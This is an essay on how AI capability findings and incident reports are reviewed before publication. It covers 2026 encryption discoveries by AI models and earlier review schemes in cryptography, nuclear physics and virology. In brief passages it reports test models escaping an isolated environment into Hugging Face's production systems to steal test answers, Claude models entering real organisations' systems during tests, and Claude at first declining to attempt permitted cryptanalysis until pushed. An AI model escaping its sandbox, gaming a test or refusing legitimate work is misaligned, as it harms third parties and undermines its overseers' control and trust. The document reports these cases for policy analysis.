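# Pre-publication review of AI capability results and incident reports

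## What is reviewed before publication, by whom, and with what power

In pre-publication review, someone other than a text's authors reads it before it becomes public and has some power to influence whether, when or in what form it appears. Governments have asked for such review, and sometimes imposed it, in cryptography, nuclear physics and virology. In artificial intelligence the idea goes back at least to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which raised the possibility of assessing AI research for risk before publishing it and the question of what sorts of assessment researchers would accept. The issue became more practical in 2026, when AI companies' own models were finding flaws in encryption and breaking into other firms' computers, and the companies had to decide whom to tell, how much, and in what order.

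### Capability disclosures and incident reports

A capability disclosure is any public statement of what an AI system can do or has found. It may be only a benchmark score, or it may be a more serious finding. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving who sent a message) that was then a candidate for a US standard. The attack cut the expected work of recovering the smallest type of HAWK key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK was not yet in use, so no systems needed repair. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June and had sent advance copies of the paper to the US government and to industry partners. It timed publication to coincide with a notice on the public mailing list of the National Institute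 of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the standards contest.

An incident report is a company's account, published or sent to an authority, of harm, a breach or unexpected behaviour involving an AI system. Some state and EU laws now require companies to send such reports to an authority. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had got out of an isolated environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI called these findings preliminary, added to them on 29 July and published a technical report on 26 August. Forlini (2026) found that the company had still not disclosed some matters after that report.

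Capability results and incident reports overlap. OpenAI said it published early to help defenders understand the event and "to help calibrate on what models are now capable of", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), so its incident report is also a capability disclosure. The OECD entered the HAWK result, a capability result, in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards, although its *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) acknowledges that the attack compromised no system in use.

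The company is usually the party that wants to publish a capability result. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that research findings bring in investment and attract talented staff. Whoever publishes first also gets the credit and the commercial advantage. Publication can also serve the public, because outsiders can catch mistakes and defenders can prepare. The case for holding back is that some findings, such as a method for breaking a cipher, help thieves as well as defenders. Wasil and colleagues add that a laboratory can release a withheld finding later but cannot recall one it has released. Companies also have commercial reasons for silence. When OpenAI left the size and training method of GPT-4 out of its 2023 report on the model, it cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications", and outsiders cannot tell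 how much each reason mattered.

Incident reports tend to reverse these interests. A company gains little from describing its own failure and may invite lawsuits, while the victims and other companies that might be making the same mistake want the details. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. In it, Anthropic refers to that disclosure, reports that Claude models had also entered real organisations' systems during tests, and urges other laboratories to search their own records. The power to delay publication, which can protect the public when a text describes an attack on a cipher, can therefore protect mainly the company when the text describes an accident.

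The reviewer may be a government agency, an outside panel, the party the finding affects (HAWK's designers, for instance) or the company's own management. The two US agencies that matter most for AI are the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. Because of its two roles, the NSA has reasons both to want a flawed cipher replaced and to want the flaw kept quiet, so a company that reports a flaw to the government may care which office receives it. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, exempts the flaws it collects under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* from the Vulnerability Equities Process, in which agencies decide whether the government will disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use.

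### Five degrees of power

Suppose a company's model finds a flaw in a cipher widely used by banks and phone makers, and a well-funded attacker could use the flaw to read encrypted traffic. The company finishes a paper on 1 March, plans to publish it on 1 April and sends the draft to a government agency. What the public learns then depends on the agency's power.

If the agency is entitled only to notice, it may read the paper and prepare for its publication. On 1 April the public gets the whole paper, including the method, and very likely an official advisory, because the agency had a month to write one.

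In a consultation, the agency can advise the company, for example to leave out the working code and wait until summer, and the company decides how much of that advice to take. The public usually cannot tell from the published text what the agency asked for. In December 2026, OpenAI described its dealings with the US government over weaknesses in deployed encryption as "close consultation on what to disclose and when".

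A reviewer with the power to delay can postpone publication. If an agency may hold a paper for 90 days, the public may get the full paper on 30 June instead of 1 April. If the delay has no end date, the agency can keep renewing it until the paper no longer matters to anyone, and the company cannot tell its customers when to expect news.

Redaction removes passages without changing the publication date. The paper comes out on 1 April without, say, the algebraic step that makes the attack work. The public learns that the cipher is weak and perhaps how weak, which is enough reason to start replacing it, but other cryptographers cannot check the claim. In 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended cuts of this kind to a paper on bird flu. Wasil and colleagues stress that the board's recommendations were not binding, so in the terms used here this was consultation,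 even though the board advised redaction. Accounts of such cases often fail to distinguish what a reviewer asks for from what it can enforce.

If a paper is vetoed, the public learns nothing on 1 April, and afterwards only what comes out through a leak, someone else's discovery of the same flaw, or official advice to change ciphers that gives no reason. A government can also withhold its own report. In October 2024, NIST and the AI safety organisation Humane Intelligence ran a two-day exercise at a conference in Virginia, in which about 40 researchers attacked AI systems and found 139 new ways around their safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the report was finished but never published, reportedly because officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. People who knew of the report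 talked to WIRED, so the public still got the number of attacks, a few examples, and competing guesses about why the report was not published.

### Peer review, testing and coordinated disclosure

Academic peer reviewers judge whether a finding is correct, new and worth publishing, while pre-publication reviewers mostly assume it is correct and consider what will happen once people know it. Checking that assumption can take weeks. Besides the HAWK attack, Mythos Preview found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The model needed about a week, and two of Anthropic's researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was right. An agency that receives such a draft two weeks before publication may be unable to judge independently whether the danger is real.

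The two sorts of review sometimes merge. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, mentions a conference that rejected four papers on ethical grounds after ethics advisers had read them. The survey defined pre-publication review as a strong norm or policy of holding "informed, substantive, and serious" discussions about the ethics of publishing. Because this definition gives nobody power over the outcome, it amounts to consultation at most.

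Pre-release testing examines a model before customers get access to it and does not require any written text. It overlaps with pre-publication review when a test finds something and the company must decide whether to write about it, as happened with Hugging Face.

The closest existing practice to pre-publication review is coordinated disclosure, which AI companies often borrow from. Under this software industry routine, the people who can fix a product flaw learn of it first, and the public learns of it after an agreed period. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has long handled such cases, and its guide, *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, divides the routine into six phases.

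1. Discovery: a researcher finds a flaw.
2. Reporting: the researcher sends a report to the vendor, or to a neutral coordinator if the vendor does not answer or many vendors share the flaw.
3. Validation and prioritisation: the vendor checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
4. Remediation: the vendor develops and tests a fix, normally a software patch.
5. Public awareness: the parties publish the flaw together with its remedy.
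6. Deployment: users install the fix.

After someone reports a software flaw, everyone involved keeps it secret until it is made public, a period called an embargo. People have long disagreed about who should decide when it ends. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, says its researchers let vendors set the date for over a decade, and that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team now gives each vendor 90 days. If the vendor releases a patch in time, the team publishes the details 30 days later. Otherwise it publishes them at the deadline, with a grace period of up to 14 days if the vendor is about to release a patch. By July 2025, 95 of 2,131 flaws had become public without a patch. This is fairly good evidence that a fixed end date changes vendors' behaviour, though it comes from the team that chose the policy.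 CISA may publish as early as 45 days after it first tries to contact a vendor that does not respond.

Of the five powers, a vendor gets notice and a delay of known length. It can argue about the text but has no veto.

AI is putting this timetable under strain, as deadlines get shorter while the backlog of unpatched flaws grows. For flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces the company's 90-day deadline with 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The target is seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software and knew of patches for only 629. Some of those reports were only days old, and the company offers extensions and tries to pace its reports.

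The routine for disclosing software flaws works badly for ciphers, because a flaw in a cipher's mathematics may have no vendor who can patch it. The remedy is to replace the cipher in every product that contains it, which can take years. CISA's procedure allows for this only by listing changes to established standards among the circumstances that may alter the timeline. In its July post, Anthropic left open what researchers should do if a model broke a cryptosystem in live use, and said the answer would need input from academia, government and industry.

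### Three things that control can mean

People who say that a company or a government should "control" a disclosure may want to keep the content secret, give defenders time before it comes out, or make sure readers understand it correctly when it does. A review can achieve one of these aims and fail at another.

Coordinated disclosure aims to keep a flaw secret until it is fixed. Project Zero observes that attackers study each security patch and quickly reconstruct the flaw behind it, even when the vendor and researcher withhold the technical details. Secrecy therefore ends soon after the fix is released. A longer embargo is not always safer. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), co-written with the NSA and Japanese, Dutch and British bodies, warns that malicious actors may find the same flaw independently in the meantime,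 and that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak.

A company can disclose that a finding exists but withhold what it is. Since 2025, Project Zero has been trying out a policy of announcing within a week that it has reported a flaw. Anthropic publishes a ledger of hashes, short digital fingerprints that reveal nothing about a finding but let anyone check later that the company had it on file. Project Zero argues that knowing a flaw exists doesn't really help an attacker, since all complex software has flaws. That seems right for software but much less certain for ciphers, which experts may believe have no flaws to find. In the AES work, Claude at first declined to try, arguing that nobody could improve on the known attacks, and the researcher had to push it repeatedly. An announcement that someone had succeeded would presumably have made it easier for others to get a model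 to try.

Understanding is the hardest of the three to manage from inside a confidential review. Anthropic sent drafts of its papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers, to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them on 30 November 2026. The attack in the papers had no practical consequences, but NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) describes widespread speculation in the days before publication that AI companies were withholding a discovery that could make modern cryptography useless. Reviewers who knew this was wrong had reason to keep quiet or speak anonymously, because the papers were not yet out. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had received a draft, did post a reassurance about cryptocurrencies. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that he asked the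 next day why that had been up to "random folks like me".

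## What earlier voluntary reviews achieved in cryptography, nuclear physics and virology

In the late 1970s, American cryptographers began arguing with their government about who should read their papers. Until then the NSA had the subject nearly to itself. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages, and in 1977 three researchers at MIT described a practical version, RSA. According to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, an appendix to a National Academies report, the government worried that foreign states might adopt codes the NSA could not break, or notice weaknesses in the codes they already used. It also worried that open research might expose American codes, some of which ran on machines built soon after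 the Second World War. But Wallerstein adds that banks and businesses needed strong encryption against fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could also damage national security.

### A letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to present more of his group's work at a symposium at Cornell University. Meyer warned that the institute and its authors might face prosecution under arms export law. He gave only a home address, but reporters at the journal *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. Admiral Bobby Inman, the agency's new director, denied that it had tried to suppress scholarly work and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

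The letter frightened people but stopped very little. USACM (1994), the US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, recounts that the MIT researchers halted distribution of their RSA paper on legal advice and later resumed it. Stanford's lawyer concluded that publishing was legal, but Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports that he also told Hellman informally that the university would defend him in court but could not go to jail for him. Hellman presented two graduate students' papers at Cornell while the students stood on the stage, because Stanford could more easily justify paying a professor's legal bills. The government took no action. Hellman had earlier tried to avoid interfering with the NSA's work, but its staff would not tell him which areas of research to stay out of.

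The secrecy orders that followed were more serious, because they had legal force. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office told Davida that he risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed its principles to anyone except federal agents. The office did not tell him why, how long the order would last or how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for the Phasorphone, a cheap voice scrambler in which several companies had expressed interest, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. The inventors protested and the press took up both cases. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978, after about two months, and the engineers' order in October.

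The NSA also tried to influence research earlier, at the grant stage. From 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF) sent it cryptography proposals for comment, but said it would not accept unexplained objections. In 1980 Inman wrote to the foundation about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of RSA's three inventors. The NSA had concluded that open publication of the probable results would seriously harm national security. The foundation funded both men anyway, but it required Adleman to show it any result that might need classifying and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to the same clause in Rivest's grant as unnecessary, because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Rivest got his money in September 1981, after MIT and the foundation had negotiated different wording.

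### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman would have preferred a law. In a 1979 speech he warned that open publication of cryptography research was harming national security, and said the NSA would seek powers to limit it unless someone found another solution. A declassified NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs describes his bill as "dead on arrival", because Congress and the Carter administration both wanted fewer Pentagon controls. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 at the NSA's request. Its nine members included university administrators and the NSA's general counsel, Daniel Schwartz. The rest were mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies.

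The group first considered compulsory review, which would have required authors to submit every paper on cryptography, as the NSA defined it, before publication. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) describes the draft legislation that the agency put to the group. The draft would have made it a crime to publish in a protected but undefined area of cryptography without the NSA's licence. The group rejected compulsion for two reasons. It did not feel able to judge how much secrecy was needed, partly because its members had neither sought nor received security clearances, and it thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system.

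It recommended a two-year trial instead. The NSA would consult the technical societies, decide which research areas the scheme covered, and invite authors in those areas to send in their manuscripts. Authors who agreed would submit their papers to the NSA and a journal at the same time, so that the security review ran alongside peer review. The agency would promptly return each manuscript with any proposed changes, cuts or delays, and explain them as far as it could. If an author disagreed, a five-member panel could review the case. The NSA's director would choose two of the members and the president's science adviser would choose three. Authors and journals would not have to take part or accept the NSA's proposals.

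The scheme was therefore a consultation, although the NSA could ask for redactions and delays. The appeal panel was a sensible addition because it gave authors a second opinion from people the agency had not picked. But the government appointed all five members, and authors had little need to appeal because they could ignore the NSA's requests.

Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He opposed any restraint. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one, with the group's own report used as evidence that controls were necessary. He said on television, in The MacNeil-Lehrer Report's *Cryptography* (1982), that academic researchers did not know what codes the NSA used and were unlikely to stumble on them, and that other countries were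 doing the same research. He did not object to the NSA reading his papers and said it could join his mailing list like anyone else.

An advisory committee of the NSF held a similar view. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research*, it proposed that authors only inform the NSA of what their papers contained, and that the agency go to court if it wanted to stop one. The committee considered the difference between informing and seeking approval crucial, though in practice the difference was smaller because the study group's scheme did not require approval either. Davida and the committee disliked that the scheme created an official procedure in which the NSA was expected to object and authors were expected to listen.

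Schwartz answered, on the same programme, that researchers could not judge the risks for themselves. A mathematician who did not know which codes the US used, or which foreign codes it could read, could not tell whether a theorem mattered to either. This seems to me the better argument on the narrow question of whether an author should ask. It does not settle whether an agency with such a strong interest in secrecy should provide the answer.

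### What the scheme achieved

By April 1982, about six months after the scheme formally began, authors had submitted some 35 papers. Schwartz said the NSA had not restrained any of them and had agreed with authors on minor changes to a few. Later in 1982, Wallerstein put the total at about 46. The NSA judged that two of these had implications for national security, and it resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data*, a 1987 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research arm of Congress, gives a total of about 200 papers by 1984. The NSA had challenged nine, of which authors modified six and withdrew three.

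The rate of objections was a little over 4% in both counts. The three withdrawals matter more than the percentage suggests because they show that a scheme with no formal veto could still lead to a paper going unpublished. The figures do not show why the authors withdrew their papers, or whether the papers were dangerous.

Pierce, by contrast, considered the scheme a failure and quoted the journalist James Bamford's verdict that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. He also mentioned a scientist who had turned down a federal grant for fear of NSA control. The submission figures are evidence against Bamford's verdict. Wallerstein says the field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so 35 submissions in six months would be at least two thirds of its output. Bamford's book also came out in 1982, when the scheme had barely started. Still, the count of 200 came from a 1984 article in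 *Science*, and the breakdown of the nine challenges came from the NSA. Outsiders could not easily tell who had skipped the review. When asked on television whether the system had done any harm, Davida replied that he didn't know what the NSA received.

Relations between the NSA and cryptographers improved. USACM found in 1994 that the NSA had made few requests, that some authors had withheld work at its request, and that researchers did not feel imposed upon. Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, had thanked the agency for helping behind the scenes to lift a secrecy order on a patent application. USACM concluded that there had been no long-term chilling effect, which was reasonable because the field had grown enormously in the meantime.

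It is much harder to show that the scheme protected any secrets. Schwartz conceded that nobody could trace the effect of a published paper, because nobody knows who reads it or what they do with it. He hoped only for some incremental advantage. The most important ideas were also public before the study group first met. *Scientific American* had described RSA in August 1977, and the inventors had received 7,000 requests for their technical report. Many years later, Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the damage was less than he had feared, but he attributed this to foreign users being slow to adopt the new codes, even when good ones were available.

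The NSA was never entirely happy with the arrangement. It disliked the precedent and saw a danger in reviewing papers at the same time as the journals did. It worried most that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might become public before anyone could stop it. As more people entered the field, partly because businesses were becoming interested, the agency expected the chance of such a paper to rise. The good record of 1982 was not enough to remove this concern, because a review that deals well with 44 harmless papers and two awkward ones may still fail on a blockbuster, particularly if its author has the right to refuse.

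Wallerstein warned against copying the scheme elsewhere without allowing for three unusual features of cryptography.

- The field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together.
- The NSA used cryptography itself and had the technical skill to judge a paper.
- Papers that would interfere with the agency's work were rare.

In most other sciences, he thought, the government would find it far harder to evaluate what a single paper meant for national security.

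Accounts of how the scheme ended conflict. Inman recalled in 2014 that it had operated for about a decade and then "fell apart" because uses of cryptography had multiplied so fast. Yet USACM described the two-year experiment as still running in 1994, by its count fourteen years after it began, and the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) said the procedure remained in effect. The council relied on USACM's report for its account of the results, so the two sources are not fully independent. Inman had moved to the CIA by the time the scheme was fully working, and he was recalling events from decades earlier. I suspect nobody abolished it. The NSA probably kept the procedure open while a growing share of researchers, many of them in companies or abroad, stopped thinking of it.

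The scheme let the NSA control the content of a handful of papers. It gained the agency little time, because the journals did not wait for the agency, and the NSA did not try to guide how the public understood the results. Corrigan-Gibbs argues that the agency had far more effect on cryptography through research funding and national standards. In the 1970s, for example, it pressed IBM to shorten the key of the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that banks came to use widely, from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56, which made finding a key by trying every possibility 256 times easier than with 64.

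### Nuclear physics, 1939 to 1942

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in New York, made the first attempt to withhold nuclear results, when governments had hardly begun to take an interest. After German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, he saw that if each splitting atom released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further atoms and set off a chain reaction, and perhaps an explosion. He therefore wanted above all to keep Germany from learning how many neutrons were released. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on the same question, to suggest that physicists might keep such results to themselves.

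Joliot-Curie and his colleagues published in *Nature* on 18 March that splitting uranium released neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, working in separate teams in New York, had similar results. They had sent papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to delay publication. Szilard and his allies appealed to the French group again, and Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was reasonable but had come too late, since American newspapers had already reported some of the work. The New York papers appeared in April. On 22 April the French group published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per split atom, which was too high but strongly suggested that a chain reaction was possible. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* blames the failure on physicists who were hungry for credit. This was surely part of it, but Joliot-Curie's reply also suggests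 a more practical problem, which is that a group would gain nothing by keeping silent if the news was coming out anyway.

Szilard then thought of a way to protect credit. Physicists would submit papers to a journal as usual, and the editors would record the date each paper arrived, then hold it until it was safe to print. If someone else later made the same discovery, the date of receipt would establish who had been first, so an author could accept a delay without giving up the credit.

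Physicists were slow to adopt the idea. As late as June 1940, the *Physical Review* printed Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson's discovery of element 93, a step on the way to plutonium, and British physicists protested. That year Gregory Breit, an American physicist, organised a committee under the National Research Council to which journal editors could refer papers on uranium. The committee had no power to forbid publication, but editors and authors mostly cooperated. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues sent the *Physical Review* their letter on the discovery of plutonium in January 1941, and the journal printed it in April 1946 with the original date of receipt. Seaborg and McMillan shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

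The same physicists who would not wait a few weeks in 1939 were willing to wait years after 1940, and I doubt the date of receipt explains all of this. By then Germany had occupied Paris, several of the leading researchers were refugees from Hitler, and most of their remaining competitors were in Britain and America, on the same side of the war. Journalists were also willing to keep quiet. Pierce notes that they generally complied when the US Office of Censorship, set up in 1941, gave them a narrow list of military subjects to avoid. A voluntary press scheme during the First World War had largely failed because publications that did not take part printed the information.

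The physicists delayed publication without setting an end date. They kept their findings secret during the delay, though Soviet physicists drew their own conclusions from the missing papers. The voluntary period was short. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, the Manhattan Project brought the Allied research groups under central control in June 1942, and officials took charge of the materials and the people as well as the papers.

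### The bird flu papers, 2011 to 2012

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, the animals researchers most often use to study how flu passes between people. In nature, H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but hardly ever passed from one person to another. The experiments suggested that a few mutations might make it spread more easily between people. The findings could help both health officials watching for dangerous strains and someone trying to make one.

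Both teams had US government funding. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature* in August 2011. The government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the manuscripts. On 20 December the government announced the board's non-binding advice that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and the details of the mutations, so that readers could not repeat the experiments.

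The editors were willing to consider cuts, but they wanted the government to provide a way for scientists with a legitimate need to get the missing details. This proved the hardest part, because there was no system for deciding which of the world's flu researchers qualified, sending them the full text and keeping it from spreading further. Export rules and freedom-of-information law made it difficult to build one quickly. In February 2012, experts meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full after a further delay.

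The board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's. Members had heard more about how the findings could help surveillance and had learned that the risk was less immediate than it had first seemed. Fouchier's revised text made clear, for instance, that ferrets infected through the air had not died. The US government had also just announced a new policy for overseeing such research. The six votes against suggest that a third of the board still saw a danger in publishing Fouchier's paper.

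*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, about four and a half months after the public request for cuts, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, about six months after the request. Ordinary peer review and revision would have taken some of that time anyway. Fouchier also had to obtain an export licence from the Dutch government, which, unlike the American board, could have stopped him from publishing.

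The board had tried to control the papers' content but only delayed their publication. Full secrecy was already impossible because Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board gave its advice. The review's most lasting effect was probably on how people interpreted the results. Early news reports had led many readers to believe that the virus was both airborne and as deadly as H5N1 in the wild, and the published papers gave a more careful account of the infections in the ferrets. In January 2012 flu researchers had also announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments of this kind to allow time for debate, which ended up lasting a year.

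## How OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government handled the 2026 encryption findings

In the autumn of 2026, according to press reports, the NSA privately asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on breaking encryption. Neither the agency nor the companies have publicly confirmed the request, whereas the flu researchers of 2012 announced their pause themselves. The official record consists of a few short statements, nearly all made between 30 November and 5 December. Other details come from reporters who do not name their sources, and often from outlets repeating those reporters.

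Many people confused two kinds of finding that the companies made. Anthropic found a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, showed drafts of its papers to outsiders and then published them in full. OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses in encryption that people use today, reported them to the government and have withheld the details.

### Private talks and a reported request to pause

The US government was already trying to move away from RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect much of the internet's traffic. A large enough quantum computer could break both. Their replacement, post-quantum cryptography, uses different mathematical problems. Two of the US post-quantum standards use lattices: ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order to speed up the switch. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) gives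 the deadlines for the most important systems as 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures, with 2035 for everything else.

According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios report that names no sources, the administration and the AI companies began private talks that summer. At least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause.

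The New York Times made the request public on 3 December. According to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the NSA had asked the two companies some weeks earlier to stop the work, and to limit any later work on the subject to a few people in close contact with the agency. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which relays a similar Financial Times account by way of a German news site, emphasizes the small teams. Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026), a Turkish summary of the same coverage, presents the pause and the small teams as alternatives.

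These versions describe rather different requests. A halt prevents new discoveries while it lasts, whereas small teams can keep making them, but fewer people can leak them and the NSA hears of each one early. The versions are consistent if the agency wanted the companies to stop, reorganise and restart with fewer people, though no source states this explicitly.

It is also unclear who complied, and VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies paused. IRIB News' *هشدار NSA به اوپنایآی و آنتروپیک درباره تحقیقات رمزنگاری با هوش مصنوعی*, from Iran's state broadcaster, cites the two newspapers for a claim that OpenAI told its researchers to stop work that might break ciphers and concentrated that work in smaller units. This would be roughly what the NSA asked for, but the claim is third-hand and deserves little weight. In their joint statement of 5 December, the companies say, in the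 present tense, that they test their models' cryptographic abilities. AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), read this as apparent confirmation that the tests continue. But the statement would be equally true of a company that had never paused, had paused and resumed, or had moved the work to a small team. The NSA did not immediately respond when AFP asked about the request.

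If the reports are right, the NSA asked for more than it did under its 1980s scheme, which covered finished manuscripts. A paused project produces no manuscript, so nobody outside the company can review the result, object to a cut or appeal.

### The lattice papers and their outside readers

Anthropic handled its lattice results much more openly. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, the company sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. It published all four papers two weeks later, on the evening of 30 November. Nobody has reported that the government asked for changes.

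The most useful readers were the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. It announced itself on 29 November and published its assessment the next day, together with the papers. Several members had had the drafts since 16 November. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a formally verified proof does not by itself establish what a result means for security. The panel judged the security implications in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

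The panel's members made their own estimate of how much computation the attack would need, with help from AI models. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short of what it needs against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks on the same standards need vastly less computation and are already far out of reach. The panel explained that the result still matters because, if designers enlarged these systems in a certain way, their resistance to quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The actual standards instead gain strength by adding more components of a fixed size, so the discovery does not lead to a practical break.

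Anthropic had also said that its attack was impractical, but a company's assurance about its own paper is weaker evidence than a calculation by outsiders who could contradict it. The panel expected others to improve the attack in the near future and left open whether the improvements would reach real systems. It advised organisations to continue the move to post-quantum standards, because breaking the older systems would take a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack requires. It recommended that they choose the highest security level they can support, combine methods based on different mathematics, and build systems in which they can quickly replace one method with another. It also asked NIST to standardise a wider range of methods, even if that meant somewhat slower ones.

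The panel also urged the laboratories to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. Cryptographers come to trust a cipher when attacks on it fail, so a company that publishes only its successful attacks withholds evidence about which ciphers are secure. Anthropic had partly met this request by reporting that it found no improvement in non-quantum attacks on any mainstream lattice system. Three of its four papers gave cryptographers more confidence in unstructured lattices, a slower alternative to the kind used in the current standards.

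The panel could only advise, since it had no power over the text. Its launch also went badly. On 29 November its website listed well-known cryptographers and promised a statement, without saying what about. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, linked to it on X, which people took as a sign of a breakthrough. Weis then said that the group was independent of Anthropic and that the post was not an announcement, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Knodel thinks everyone should have waited for the disclosure. That was a lot to ask of the public when the people who had read the drafts could not say that the news was harmless. Hours before the papers came out, two House Democrats, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and federal officials, according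 to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

### The statements of 2 to 5 December

The US government issued two statements on 2 December, both by early afternoon. The NSA issued the first alone, and Tsai (2026) quotes it in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. In it, the agency told owners of national security systems, which hold classified information or run military operations, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some encryption now in use. Together with quantum computing, these discoveries posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

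In the second, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director also told industry and the public that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. But "in consultation with these technology companies", they judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

The two statements are compatible. A threat can be significant over ten years without being immediate, and military secrets often have to last longer than ten years. One reason the NSA gave for haste was that adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic to read once they are able to. The phrase "immediate and widespread" also does not exclude a threat that is immediate for a few targets, or one that becomes widespread later. Neither statement named a company, an algorithm or a date.

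Late that evening, eight companies said they strongly supported the faster transition. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Their signatures suggest that large companies took the advice seriously, but do not necessarily show that all of them knew what had prompted it. Sabah says officials had briefed Apple, Amazon and others, who wanted more detail from the government.

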